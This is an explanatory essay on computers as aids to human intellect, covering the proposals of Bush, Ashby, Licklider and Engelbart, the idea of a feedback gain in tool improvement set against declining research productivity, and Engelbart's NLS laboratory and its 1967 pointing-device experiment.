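# Computers as aids to human intellect and the decline of research productivity

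## The question: do better tools make better toolmakers?

Intelligence augmentation means giving people better tools, notations, methods and training so that they can think through or solve more, without changing the brain. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, the American engineers Vannevar Bush and Douglas Engelbart and the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that computers could do this for scientists and other professionals. Engelbart also expected the gains to compound. Under a strategy he called bootstrapping, a team would use the tools it built to make the next ones better and sooner.

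Computing then became much cheaper. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a fixed amount of computation had fallen about seven-trillion-fold from calculation by hand to the computers of 2006, with most of the fall coming after the Second World War. By his figures, a unit of computing power cost roughly 190 billion times as much on a typical device of the 1940s as on a typical machine of 2000 to 2006. The cost kept falling after 2006, but Coyle and Hampton found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) that the fall had slowed since the mid-2010s. By the time Nordhaus wrote, computers had spread through nearly all of science and industry.

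Research became less productive over much the same decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that US research productivity fell by a factor of about 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research productivity here means the proportional growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers working on it, which is the number the research budget could hire at the wage of a highly educated worker. For example, if 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and the same 2% now takes 10,000, research productivity in crops has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, although yields grow as fast as ever. For a whole economy, the usual proxy for technology is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

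These two trends seem to conflict. The measure counts the people a budget could hire, regardless of how well equipped they are, so a computer that doubled what each researcher achieved should also double research productivity, all else being equal. Computers may have done less for research than their advocates hoped, or they may have helped a great deal while something else lowered productivity faster than they raised it. The statistic may also be a poor measure of what happened. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing where gains can be lost between a better tool and a better toolmaker.

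### The loop and its four links

A tool changes a researcher's tasks, which changes the researcher's output. That output adds to technology, including better tools, which researchers then use to start the cycle again.

Suppose a chemist spends two days a week on arithmetic, and her laboratory buys a computer that can do it in an hour. The gain may stop there if she never learns to program the computer, or if looking after it takes up the two days it saved. If she does get the two days back, she may spend them on grant applications, or be unable to run more experiments because everyone is waiting for the same spectrometer. If she does run more experiments and publishes more results, other laboratories may already have found the same things, or nobody may build on them. If industry does build on them, the product may be a better dye, which is progress but does not help anyone do chemistry or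 design computers, so the loop ends there.

So the loop can fail at any link, and a failure at one link is compatible with complete success at the links before it.

The economist Robin Hanson described such circuits more generally in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of his exchanges with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Some of these relations form cycles, in which A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When the cycles are short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson thinks such bursts usually end soon, and he counts at most three in human history that had a large and sustained effect on the growth of the world economy. His account focuses on relations between tools and leaves the user in the background. The four-link version includes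 the researcher, because a powerful tool can't aid another unless someone is able to use it and has a reason to.

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) had already complained that people who thought about computers as aids usually pictured only a "one-pass improvement", in which the machine speeds up a task and nothing further follows. He contrasted this with what he called regenerative interaction, in which better means of handling symbols let a person form better concepts, which the person then uses to organise still more powerful ways of handling symbols. The cycle he describes there takes place within a single person's way of working. It could repeat many times without any discovery reaching the outside world, which makes it shorter than the loop through technology and harder to observe.

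### Augmentation, artificial intelligence and the improver

Engelbart defines augmentation as helping a person understand or solve problems sooner, do so better, or handle problems that were previously beyond them. He treats the computer as only one part of the system to improve, which also includes the trained person and their other artifacts, language, methodology and training.

Artificial intelligence, by contrast, aims at machines that do intellectual work themselves. Engelbart was willing to say that his programme would amplify intelligence, but he meant the intelligence of the combined system of person and aids, and he disclaimed any attempt to raise a person's native intelligence. He also thought that research on augmentation could start building useful systems with existing computers, without waiting for more intelligent ones.

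The boundary between augmentation and artificial intelligence is blurry in practice, because it depends partly on how high a level of work the machine does unaided. Engelbart divided the processes in any piece of work into those a person carries out alone, those an artifact carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. Even typing a memorandum is a composite, since the fingers press the keys and the typewriter puts the ink on the paper. In 1963, he observed, artifacts played an explicit part only in the lower-order capabilities, while people did the planning, selecting and supervising. He expected computers to help at the higher levels too, by arranging and displaying the material a planner works on. An AI system that chooses an experiment, runs it and interprets the result goes further, because it takes over processes that Engelbart left to people.

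Economists distinguish complements, which make a researcher's remaining work more valuable, from substitutes, which do the work in the researcher's place. One machine can be both. Nordhaus reproduces a 1909 test in which a clerk took nine minutes to add a long list of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs adding machine. (Burroughs made the machine and reported the test, so the sixfold advantage may be exaggerated.) The machine was a substitute for the clerk's adding. If the clerk also had to decide which accounts looked wrong, it was a complement to that part of the job, because the totals came sooner and left more time for judging them. For a clerk employed only to add, it was only a substitute. While a tool is a complement, each round of the loop still depends on a person doing something. If a tool could substitute for all of a researcher's work, the loop would no longer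 be limited by that person's hours or brain.

An improver is whoever or whatever makes improvements, whether a single researcher, a laboratory, a research community or an AI system. A laboratory can become a better improver by hiring well or organising itself better, even if none of its members grows any cleverer. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observes that agriculture, science and computers each brought large gains, but no human improver could use those gains to get a bigger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental procedures. An AI system might be able to use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms. Yudkowsky describes three scenarios, and gives this as the argument for the one in which machine intelligence improves explosively. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the question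 to the AI industry, where companies already use AI systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data for the next systems. It argues that if AI came to automate AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

### Feedback gain

One trip round the loop converts an improvement into a further improvement. The feedback gain, written k, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round. Say a new tool makes a group of toolmakers 10% better at their work, and k is 0.2. The next round adds 2%, the round after that 0.4%, then 0.08%, and the total (simply adding the percentages, without compounding them) approaches 12.5%. For any k between 0 and 1,

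total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − k).

If k is 1.2, the formula no longer applies because the sum grows without limit. The 10% leads to 12%, then 14.4%, then about 17.3%, and each round exceeds the last as long as k stays at 1.2. But if the easiest improvements come first, k may start above 1 and later drop below it.

Feedback can amplify a gain substantially even when k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the loop doubles the first gain, and at k = 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, so an initial 10% gain becomes 100%. Toolmakers in that position would be right to say that their tools had transformed their work, but their progress would still stop unless a new improvement came from outside the loop.

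Roughly simplified, k is the product of what the four links pass on. If each link passed on 70% of the proportional gain it received, a 10% improvement in tools would lead to a further improvement of about 2.4%. k would then be 0.24, even though no single link had performed badly. For k to exceed 1, at least one link must pass on a larger proportional gain than it receives.

Yudkowsky borrows the symbol k from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps from a pile of uranium and graphite. After each of the early steps, the neutron level rose and then levelled off because k was below 1. After the last step k was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. The doubling was this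 slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, whether the gains from better tools grow depends on k, but how fast they grow also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, and a round that requires a new chip factory takes far longer than one that requires only new software.

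Yudkowsky warns that he is not arguing by analogy. An important difference between the two cases is that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance at which layer of uranium the pile would sustain itself, while nobody understands problem-solving ability nearly that well. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, reduced the matter to a "proportionality thesis," which he called the key issue in the debate: an increase in the intelligence of certain systems yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Taken literally, this means k is exactly 1, the boundary between dying out and growing.

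### Three claims about tools

People who argue about computers and progress often conflate three claims: that tools helped researchers, that tools sped up progress, and that tools made tools improve faster. Each claim needs different evidence, since one can be true without the next being true.

Whether tools helped researchers is a question about tasks and output. One can study it by comparing the same people with and without the tool, as Burroughs did with its clerk, or laboratories that adopted a tool early with those that adopted it late. Tools could have helped researchers even if overall progress slowed.

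The claim that tools raised the rate of progress is harder to test, because it requires comparing the twentieth century with one that had no computers. Research productivity might have fallen faster without them, so its decline does not refute the claim. Steady economic growth does not confirm it either, because the number of researchers rose throughout.

Better tools can speed up the improvement of tools only if they help people make the next ones. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of about 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and about 64% a year after 1980, as one would expect if engineers with better computers were designing better computers sooner. But the semiconductor industry was also adding many more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues document, and the faster fall in cost does not by itself show how much came from the tools and how much from the additional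 people.

It is easy to find people moving from the claim that computers help with ordinary work to the claim that they help people make better tools. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic* asked in disbelief whether an office worker with modern computer tools could be only 10% more productive than one with the equipment of 1950, and then added, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Someone could reasonably answer the two questions differently. A short summary of another Yudkowsky post, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008), does so, saying that the computer mouse raised productivity but did not do much for people's productivity at creating further gains.

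The claim that k is above 1 is stronger than the claims that tools helped researchers, sped up progress and sped up their own improvement, because a k of 0.5 would be enough for all three. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky doubted that the advantage of using computers to make computers was large enough to sustain a k above 1, though he gave no calculation.

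## What Bush, Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart proposed

The early proposals for machine-aided thinking aimed to speed up different parts of a thinker's work. Bush wanted machines to find documents. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and regulation in machines and living things), wanted them to pick answers out of many possibilities. Licklider wanted them to do the clerical work that comes before a decision, and Engelbart wanted to redesign a person's whole way of working around them. They supported these ideas mostly with arguments, plus a few observations, one small working machine and one very small experiment.

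### Finding what others have already written

During the Second World War, Bush directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, where he coordinated the work of about six thousand scientists. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) proposed that in peacetime they make the scientific record usable. He thought scientists were publishing far more than anyone could make real use of, and that an investigator had no time to grasp the conclusions of thousands of others, let alone remember them. His example was Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which was lost for a generation because it did not reach the few people able to understand and extend it. Bush was sure that similar losses were still happening, but he named no other case and did not estimate how many there were. In the loop from tools to toolmakers, a loss like Mendel's occurs after the researcher has done the work.

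Part of Bush's answer was microfilm, which could already shrink a page twentyfold in each direction without making it illegible. He assumed the reduction would eventually reach a hundredfold, cutting the area by a factor of 10,000, so that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit in a matchbox and a library of a million volumes in one end of a desk. The film for the encyclopaedia would cost a nickel. He also argued that Leibniz's calculating machine failed because it took more labour to build than it could have saved, and Babbage's because it cost too much to make and maintain. By 1945, though, factories were making complicated, reliable parts such as radio tubes for thirty cents each.

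Shrinking a library does not make it easier to find things in it. Librarians file documents by letter or number, and a reader has to trace an item down from class to subclass. Bush considered this artificial, because the mind jumps from one item to the next by association, along a web of trails in the brain. He therefore imagined the memex, a mechanised private file and library in which a person would keep all their books, records and letters. He called it an "enlarged intimate supplement" to memory. The memex would also hold trails, linking related items directly. A chemist who had linked a paper on dyes to a table of solubilities could go straight from one to the other years later, without recalling how a library had classified either.

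The memex would shorten searches and preserve connections, but the person would still do the reading and judging. Bush separated creative from repetitive thought and said that for mature thought "there is no mechanical substitute". Repetitive thought included arithmetic, but also combining facts by established logical rules once someone had chosen the facts and the rules. Bush considered that choice creative and was willing to leave the rest to a machine.

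Bush had some practical experience of fast retrieval. According to the history *Memory expanded*, he worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1938 and 1940 on a "rapid selector" for business records, with money from Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register company. His estimates for microfilm also extended real trends. But he only conjectured, from how the mind seems to work, that trails would serve researchers better than an index, and he did not compare people using the two. A trail also helps only after somebody has noticed the connection and recorded it, and a botanist who had never heard of Mendel would have had no trail leading to him. Bush's partial answer was that encyclopaedias would come with trails already in them, which users could load into the memex and extend, but this assumes that the people who made the trails had recognised work as important as Mendel's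 in their own day.

### Selecting the right answer

Ashby wanted a machine to do much of the choosing that Bush left to people. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he argued that society had built a civilisation beyond its own understanding and could not expect someone clever enough to rescue it, since intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared this to the position of Roman engineers, who might have thought of breeding stronger slaves when they needed an engine. A modern workman had about a thousand horsepower available but supplied only a tenth of one horsepower from his own muscles. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, 10,000 to 1, would give a person of average IQ the equivalent of an IQ of a million.

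Ashby needed a working definition of intelligence to design such an amplifier, and he chose the power of appropriate selection. He argued that producing right answers is easy because any random process does it eventually. His example was a correct trigonometric equation of 13 symbols. If each symbol can be any of 50, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits can encode the equation. He calculated that if the left and right turns of a colliding air molecule are read as binary digits, the molecules in one cubic centimetre spell out the equation correctly more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they also spell out every wrong equation. In his view, a child who doodles symbols at random becomes a mathematician by no longer writing the wrong ones. He thought that the achievement of geniuses also lies in what they reject, and that people admired them for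 the wrong thing.

Ashby argued that the designer of a selecting machine could make a small selection that sets a larger one going, in answer to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. He compared the designer to a stoker, who can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal. A medieval engineer would have said that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in, and the law of conservation of energy seems to support him. But the stoker's muscles only move the coal into the furnace, and the coal supplies the main power.

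Ashby measured selections in bits, where choosing one item out of N is a selection of log₂ N bits. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit. That choice determines a selection of 15.6 bits by his secretary, who has to pick out Green's number from 50,000 others in the telephone directory.

The example also exposes a weakness in the measure, which is that bits count how many alternatives somebody has excluded but not how hard it was to know which ones to exclude. Looking up a number takes no insight, however thick the directory, and the secretary could do it quickly only because the telephone company had already matched names to numbers and put them in order. Nobody has compiled a comparable directory for most research problems.

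For problems without a directory, Ashby proposed coupling the system in question to a second one that tests whether the first meets the goal. The second system disturbs the first at random until it does, so the pair can come to rest only in a state that satisfies the goal. He proposed applying this method to a whole society, with goals such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and no family earning less than £500 a year, and said that people could start building such machines at once.

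Ashby had one working example, the Homeostat, made of four boxes that act on one another electrically and built to keep four needles steady in the middle. If a bystander changes the settings at random and the needles drift, the machine tries one combination of settings after another, out of about 300,000 that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles are steady again. Ashby did not know in advance which combinations would work, so the Homeostat is good evidence that a machine can find a solution its designer did not foresee. We can infer little from it about economies, where each trial would take months or years, harm people if it failed, and change the conditions for the next trial.

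Games are a fairer test because a program can try many moves without harm and the rules determine who wins. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of chess. A program limited to the good moves its programmer lists can play no better than the programmer, but one that generates more alternatives and records its successes and failures can play better. In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the chapter that later reprinted Ashby's essay, the editor noted that artificial intelligence commonly used Ashby's method, and that a program had beaten the world backgammon champion while the book was in preparation.

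In economists' terms, Ashby's amplifier is mainly a substitute for human thinking. A person states what would count as a solution, and the machine does the rest.

### Getting into a position to think

Licklider looked for a division of labour between people and computers. He first tried to find out what technical thinking consists of, but could find no study of scientists or engineers that resembled the time-and-motion studies of factory work. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own working hours. Licklider (1960) reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that he soon found the main thing he did was keep records, and he gave up recording in the detail he had planned.

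Licklider reported that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but the relations were obvious as soon as the graphs were finished. To compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, he had to calculate for several hours, because no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. Once the results were comparable, he saw what he needed to know within a few seconds.

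The 85% figure is Licklider's estimate of his own time. He admitted that the sample was inadequate and said he hoped he was not typical but feared he was. The figure also depends on where he drew the line between preparation and thinking, since someone plotting a graph by hand may be thinking about it while plotting. Even a machine that did all the preparation instantly would save only 85% of the time.

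Licklider also wrote that his choice of problems had depended, to an embarrassing extent, on whether the clerical work was feasible. A machine that took over the calculating would therefore save him time and also let him choose problems he had been avoiding. A record of how he spent his time could not measure that second benefit.

Computers in 1960 could not help much with any of this, because they needed a complete procedure in advance. Licklider imagined a commander trying to use one during a battle. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints twenty feet of numbers that only suggest a further simulation. By then the battle is long over. Licklider wanted the computer to take part while the person was still working out what the problem was. Many problems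 are too hard to think through beforehand, and he expected people to solve them faster by guided trial and error, with a computer exposing flaws in their reasoning as they went.

In the partnership Licklider called symbiosis, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle situations so unlikely that no one had programmed the computer for them. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a testable model, run it against data, plot the results, retrieve information and do the other routine work between decisions. It might also recognise patterns or suggest a diagnosis, but in a clearly secondary role. Licklider did not count as symbiosis some large automated control systems of the time, in which people did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate and so helped the machine more than it helped them.

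### Five obstacles and a temporary partnership

Licklider acknowledged that neither the equipment nor the programs for his partnership existed, and he listed five obstacles.

Large computers were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so Licklider proposed that many users share each one. He pictured "thinking centers" in ten or fifteen years that would combine the functions of a library with those of a shared computer and connect to one another over communication lines. Computing costs later fell, as Nordhaus measured, until one person could afford a whole computer.

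Memory was also expensive. Storing a substantial part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars. Licklider concluded that computers would hold the numerical results and the references while books stayed on the shelf. He was more cautious than Bush, who had wanted to put the whole library in a desk. Organising the memory was also difficult, because a computer normally finds an item by its location, whereas people ask for things by name or by pattern. Licklider described a scheme by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin in which the machine follows a branching path one character at a time, so that a search for a half-remembered name leads to similar names.

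Licklider thought that language might be the most serious obstacle to close cooperation between people and computers. People tell one another what they want done and leave the steps to the other person, but a computer needs each step. His example of how people pursue goals was a traveller from Boston to Los Angeles, who starts without a detailed itinerary and keeps correcting course. Licklider saw two ways to give computers goals. One was to write programs that work out their own procedures, and the other was to build a stock of routines that a person can call up by name and string together. He expected the second to be feasible sooner, although researchers had neglected it.

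Finally, most computers offered no better way to communicate with their users than an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted person and machine to draw and write on the same surface, as two engineers do with a pencil and pad. He also discussed speech recognition. Two or three years earlier, specialists had expected to wait ten to fifteen years for machines that could recognise a sizeable vocabulary. By 1960 some of them expected to wait perhaps five, largely because they could now analyse speech signals with computers. If they were right, computers were speeding up the development of better ways to communicate with computers. But the evidence was a change in forecasts, and nobody had yet built such a machine.

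Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent. He conceded to enthusiasts for artificial intelligence that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and noted that one program already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He was more confident that those years would be the most creative in human history, but his only argument for this was the benefits he expected from the partnership.

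### How a faster step changes the steps above it

Licklider's division of labour leaves a person's own methods largely unchanged, but Engelbart expected those methods to change and thought most of the benefit would come from this. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, he considered it unlikely that intelligence was what limited a person's effectiveness. He saw no reason why a concerted programme should not increase personal effectiveness as much as transport had increased mobility since the days of the horse and the sailing ship.

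Engelbart named four means by which a culture extends a person's native abilities. Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers. Language consists of the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them. Methodology is the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems, and training makes the person skilled enough to use the other three. He called the person and these four means together the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

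Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's idea of amplifying intelligence because he thought people could only match existing intelligence better to its problems. He changed his mind after considering where a computer program's apparent intelligence comes from. Taking the program apart reveals simpler instructions, then circuits, then transistors, none of which is intelligent. The apparent intelligence comes from how the parts are organised. If this is also true of people, reorganising abilities a person already has can raise the intelligence of the whole system.

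He pictured those abilities as a hierarchy. Writing a memorandum involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Each of these breaks down into smaller steps, down to single pencil strokes, and the memorandum may itself be a step in organising a committee. Many higher-level abilities depend on the same low-level one, so a change at the bottom can affect much of a person's work.

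Engelbart's main example was an imaginary writing machine, an early conception of word processing. The machine is a fast electric typewriter that prints an invisible code with each character. When the user sweeps a pencil-like reader along a printed line, the machine retypes the line automatically. It stores the characters, so the user can sweep faster than it types. The machine makes it easier to copy existing text but changes nothing else about writing.

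Suppose that rearranging a long draft takes a day of retyping on an ordinary typewriter and half an hour on the new machine. A writer using the typewriter will plan the order carefully beforehand and rearrange the draft once, if at all. The new machine makes it practical to type out thoughts in any order, look at them, and rearrange them whenever the writer sees a better order. Engelbart expected such a writer to be able to follow more complicated lines of thought, because a tangled draft would be easy to fix. Easy updating also lets the writer keep special files that contribute to the current work and grow from it. With those files, the writer can devise still more elaborate procedures, which would have been too much trouble before.

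Changes in higher-level methods can also make lower-level ones useful. Once the writer keeps such files, a consistent way of labelling paragraphs may be worth learning, though it was pointless when everything sat in one pile of paper. Engelbart called such possibilities latent because they had always been available, but no higher-level method had used them. He thought it would take a person a long time to exhaust the improvements that followed from the one change.

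This is a plausible way for a link in the loop to pass on more than it receives. Saving most of a day on each rearrangement is a limited gain, while a method of composing that was previously impractical could be worth far more. But the larger gain isn't guaranteed, because the writer may rearrange the draft once, as before, and finish sooner, or may keep rearranging a draft that was good enough the first time. Nobody had used the machine, so Engelbart was conjecturing about what its user would do, and he made that clear by writing "would" and "probably".

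In Engelbart's plan, the computer would extend the same principle from copying text to displaying ideas. It would store the links between statements and assemble whatever view the user asked for, such as every statement that bears on one consideration in an argument. To make this easier to picture, Engelbart described an "augmented architect", an example he acknowledged was fictional, working at a screen three feet across. The architect enters the thickness of a floor and the height of a wall, and the computer redraws the building. It calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and it traces the occupants' daily movements to find where they will get in one another's way. The architect stores the design on tape together with the reasoning behind it, so that a colleague can examine both and add to them.

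### A pencil tied to a brick

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart proposed that the physical means people use to handle symbols, such as pencil and paper, also directly affect their language and their capacity for intellectual work. This broader idea, which he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, lay behind the writing machine. He acknowledged a counter-argument to Whorf, that people who often need a concept will find an easier way to express it.

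Engelbart had no better means of handling symbols to test, so he and his colleagues made an existing one worse by tying a pencil to a brick. They timed the writing of one seven-word sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." The times come from *Augmenting Human Intellect*, and the speeds are calculated from them.

| Method | Time | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds | 60 words a minute |
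| Pencil, ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds | 21 words a minute |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds | 6 words a minute |
| Pencil tied to a brick, writing large | 42 seconds | 10 words a minute |

Engelbart found that attaching a pencil to a brick made writing about three times slower. Writing larger recovered some of the speed but used more paper, and writing the test passage twice tired the hand and arm. He then asked how civilisation would have developed if this had been the best pencil available. He supposed that commerce and government would have kept different records, fewer people would have worked through long calculations or arguments, and written symbols would have evolved to need less movement.

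Engelbart measured the speed of a low-level step, reporting one time for each method without saying how many people he tested. Everything he said about civilisation was inference, and he claimed only that it gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support. Ted Nelson, an early advocate of hypertext, remarked in a passage reproduced in *Doug Engelbart* that Engelbart had demonstrated the opposite of augmentation because he had no system to show yet. In a later talk quoted in Roach's *Writing Bricks* (2024), Engelbart explained that it is only "a matter of happenstance" that the size of our bodies and tools lets us write as fast as we do, and that books and academic work would be very different if writing were slow and tedious.

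Slow writing plausibly holds thinking back, but faster writing would not necessarily advance it to the same degree, because extra speed saves little once a writer can put words down as fast as they come to mind. In Engelbart's experiment, the typewriter was almost three times as fast as the pencil, nearly as large an advantage as an ordinary pencil had over one tied to a brick. If writing speed shaped thought as strongly as he supposed, people who typed should already have had a considerable intellectual advantage over people who wrote by hand, and he offered no evidence that they did. He could have replied that a typewriter speeds up only the first draft, while his writing machine would speed up revision. The important thing would then be the ability to rearrange text, which the brick experiment did not test.

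Engelbart left the brick out of the matching passage in his 1963 version. He kept another thought experiment, which asked how vocabulary and education would change if everyone had a cheap pocket device that could find and display any dictionary definition in under three seconds. He also asked readers to treat the framework as tentative, not as a detailed prediction or a set of facts.

### Taking the quickest gains first

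Engelbart was the only one of the four to turn the idea of compounding gains into a research plan. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He expected the quickest gains to come from giving a person minute-by-minute use of a computer with a display screen, together with new working methods that took advantage of it. He chose computer programming as the task for the first prototype. Programmers would have to build each later version of the system, so a tool that made them better at programming would directly help them build the next one.

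Engelbart's laboratory later built such tools, including the mouse and an early hypertext system. He based his 1962 plan on the expectation that any one improvement would trigger a chain of others, which he thought would continue until every discipline that could contribute had stopped advancing. He did not estimate how large each improvement would be relative to the one before, so the plan leaves open whether the feedback gain would be above or below 1.

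## Engelbart's laboratory and the dispute over what it shows

Engelbart tried out his plan at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. In 1962 Licklider became the first head of the computing office at ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, and by early 1963 he had found money for the project. NASA also contributed. Engelbart set up the Augmentation Research Center, which built a computer system called NLS (for "oNLine System") and used it for its own work. The laboratory later lost most of its staff and its funding. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about why a team so well placed to improve its own tools had not moved far ahead of everyone else.

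### A team that worked in its own system

In *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart and English (1968) explained that the researchers were also the subjects of their experiment. Their main aim was to learn how to augment people in many fields. By starting with themselves, they would also get a system suited to developing complicated computer systems, so each improvement could help with the next. They called this work "recursive".

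According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, Engelbart chose his own team to use the tools it built, partly because its members could give quick feedback and partly because they knew what was technically possible. For example, a programmer who loses an hour a day looking for the right lines in long programs might write a command that finds them. Her colleagues could start saving time with it the next morning and tell her by lunch what was wrong with it, whereas an outside customer might take months to report the same fault.

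The team came to depend on the system. By 1967 its members had been using it for two years to write most of their internal memos and all their proposals and reports. Nobody retyped any of the *Study For The Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques (1967)* by hand once it was in the computer, even for the final copy. The Doug Engelbart Institute says that by 1968 the team was using NLS for all its knowledge work, from source code to project plans. That year, however, Engelbart and English described doing all their work on line as a goal, and the newest version of the system as only just becoming operational.

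A file in NLS was an outline of numbered statements, in which 3E4 was the fourth statement under 3E. A reader could ask to see only the top two levels, only the first line of each statement, or only the statements in which "memory" came within four words of "allocation". A skilled user might change these settings several times in a few seconds. A link could refer to a statement by its number or its name, but only the name stayed the same if someone rearranged the file. The team wrote programs in the same outline form as prose, so a programmer could look at the outline of a program and open only the part that needed work.

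Users moved the mouse with one hand and gave commands with the other on a keyset, a device with five keys that they pressed in combinations, like piano chords. "D" and "W", for example, meant "delete word". Engelbart claimed that a skilled user could correct a typing error faster than a colleague could point it out.

The programming languages were the clearest case of tools for making tools. A compiler translates a program from a language people can write into instructions a machine can run. The team built a compiler-compiler, Tree Meta, which produced a compiler from a description of the language. Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, reports that they used it to create their other compilers and to move NLS from one type of computer to another. Tree Meta presumably made each later compiler easier to build, but Barnes gives no figure for how much easier.

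Home-made equipment also took up staff time. In 1968 the computer drew pictures on small screens in a machine room, where video cameras filmed them and sent the images to monitors in the offices. Keeping the displays running took one and a half of the team's seventeen people, or about 9% of the staff. The laboratory gained time overall only if NLS saved the others more than that.

### The 1968 demonstration

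In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco. He sat at a console on stage while a projector showed his display on a twenty-foot screen. The computer was about thirty miles away at SRI. His commands reached it over a telephone line, and two leased microwave links brought the pictures back. The equipment used up most of his grant, and Barnes thinks the project would have been in financial trouble if the demonstration had failed.

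Engelbart's demonstration worked. He collapsed a document into one-line headings and opened it again with the mouse. He displayed a diagram of the links between documents and brought up video of a colleague at SRI in a corner of the screen so they could talk while looking at the same text. At the time, most programmers submitted punched cards and waited for a printout.

According to Barnes, the audience was excited, but the commercial computer industry considered this way of working impractical. The demonstration proved that the system existed and that practised people could use it fluently, but not whether earlier versions had helped them build the latest one faster.

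### Measuring how fast people point

The laboratory did run one careful experiment, which compared devices for the small step of pointing at something on a screen. English, Engelbart and M. A. Berman published the results in 1967.

| Device | How the user worked it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Rolled a small wooden case over the table | Fastest and most accurate for experienced users |
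| Light pen | Pointed a pen at the screen | Faster than the mouse for beginners, but tiring |
| Knee control | Pushed a lever with the knee | Fastest for beginners, though the cursor moved erratically |
| Grafacon | Moved a knob on a pivoting arm | Better at selecting words than single characters |
| Joystick | Tilted a stick, in either of two modes | Slowest and least accurate for both groups |

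The subjects were eight people who knew the system and three who had never used it or the devices. Each trial imitated an interruption in typing. When a pattern of x's appeared, the subject struck the space bar, moved the same hand to the device, moved the cursor to the target in the middle of the pattern and pressed a switch. (With the knee control, the hand could stay at the keyboard.) The target was either a single x, representing a character, or a group of five, representing a word. The computer recorded the cursor's position every hundredth of a second and separately timed how long the hand took to reach the device.

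The experienced subjects had two minutes to practise with each device before they selected 32 characters and 32 words with it. Later they went through the devices again in reverse order. The beginners had no practice period and selected 80 characters with each device.

To allow for errors, the experimenters estimated that correcting a wrong selection would take about 30% of the average selection time. So

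adjusted time = average time × (1 + 0.3 × error rate).

A device that took two seconds on average and produced one error in every ten selections would have an adjusted time of 2.06 seconds. For experienced users the mouse came first with or without the penalty, because it was faster and more accurate than the other devices. The beginners did better with the knee control, mainly because they did not have to move a hand to it. English and his colleagues had built the knee control too late for the main tests with experienced users, but in a few check tests those users were slower and less accurate with it than with the mouse and the light pen.

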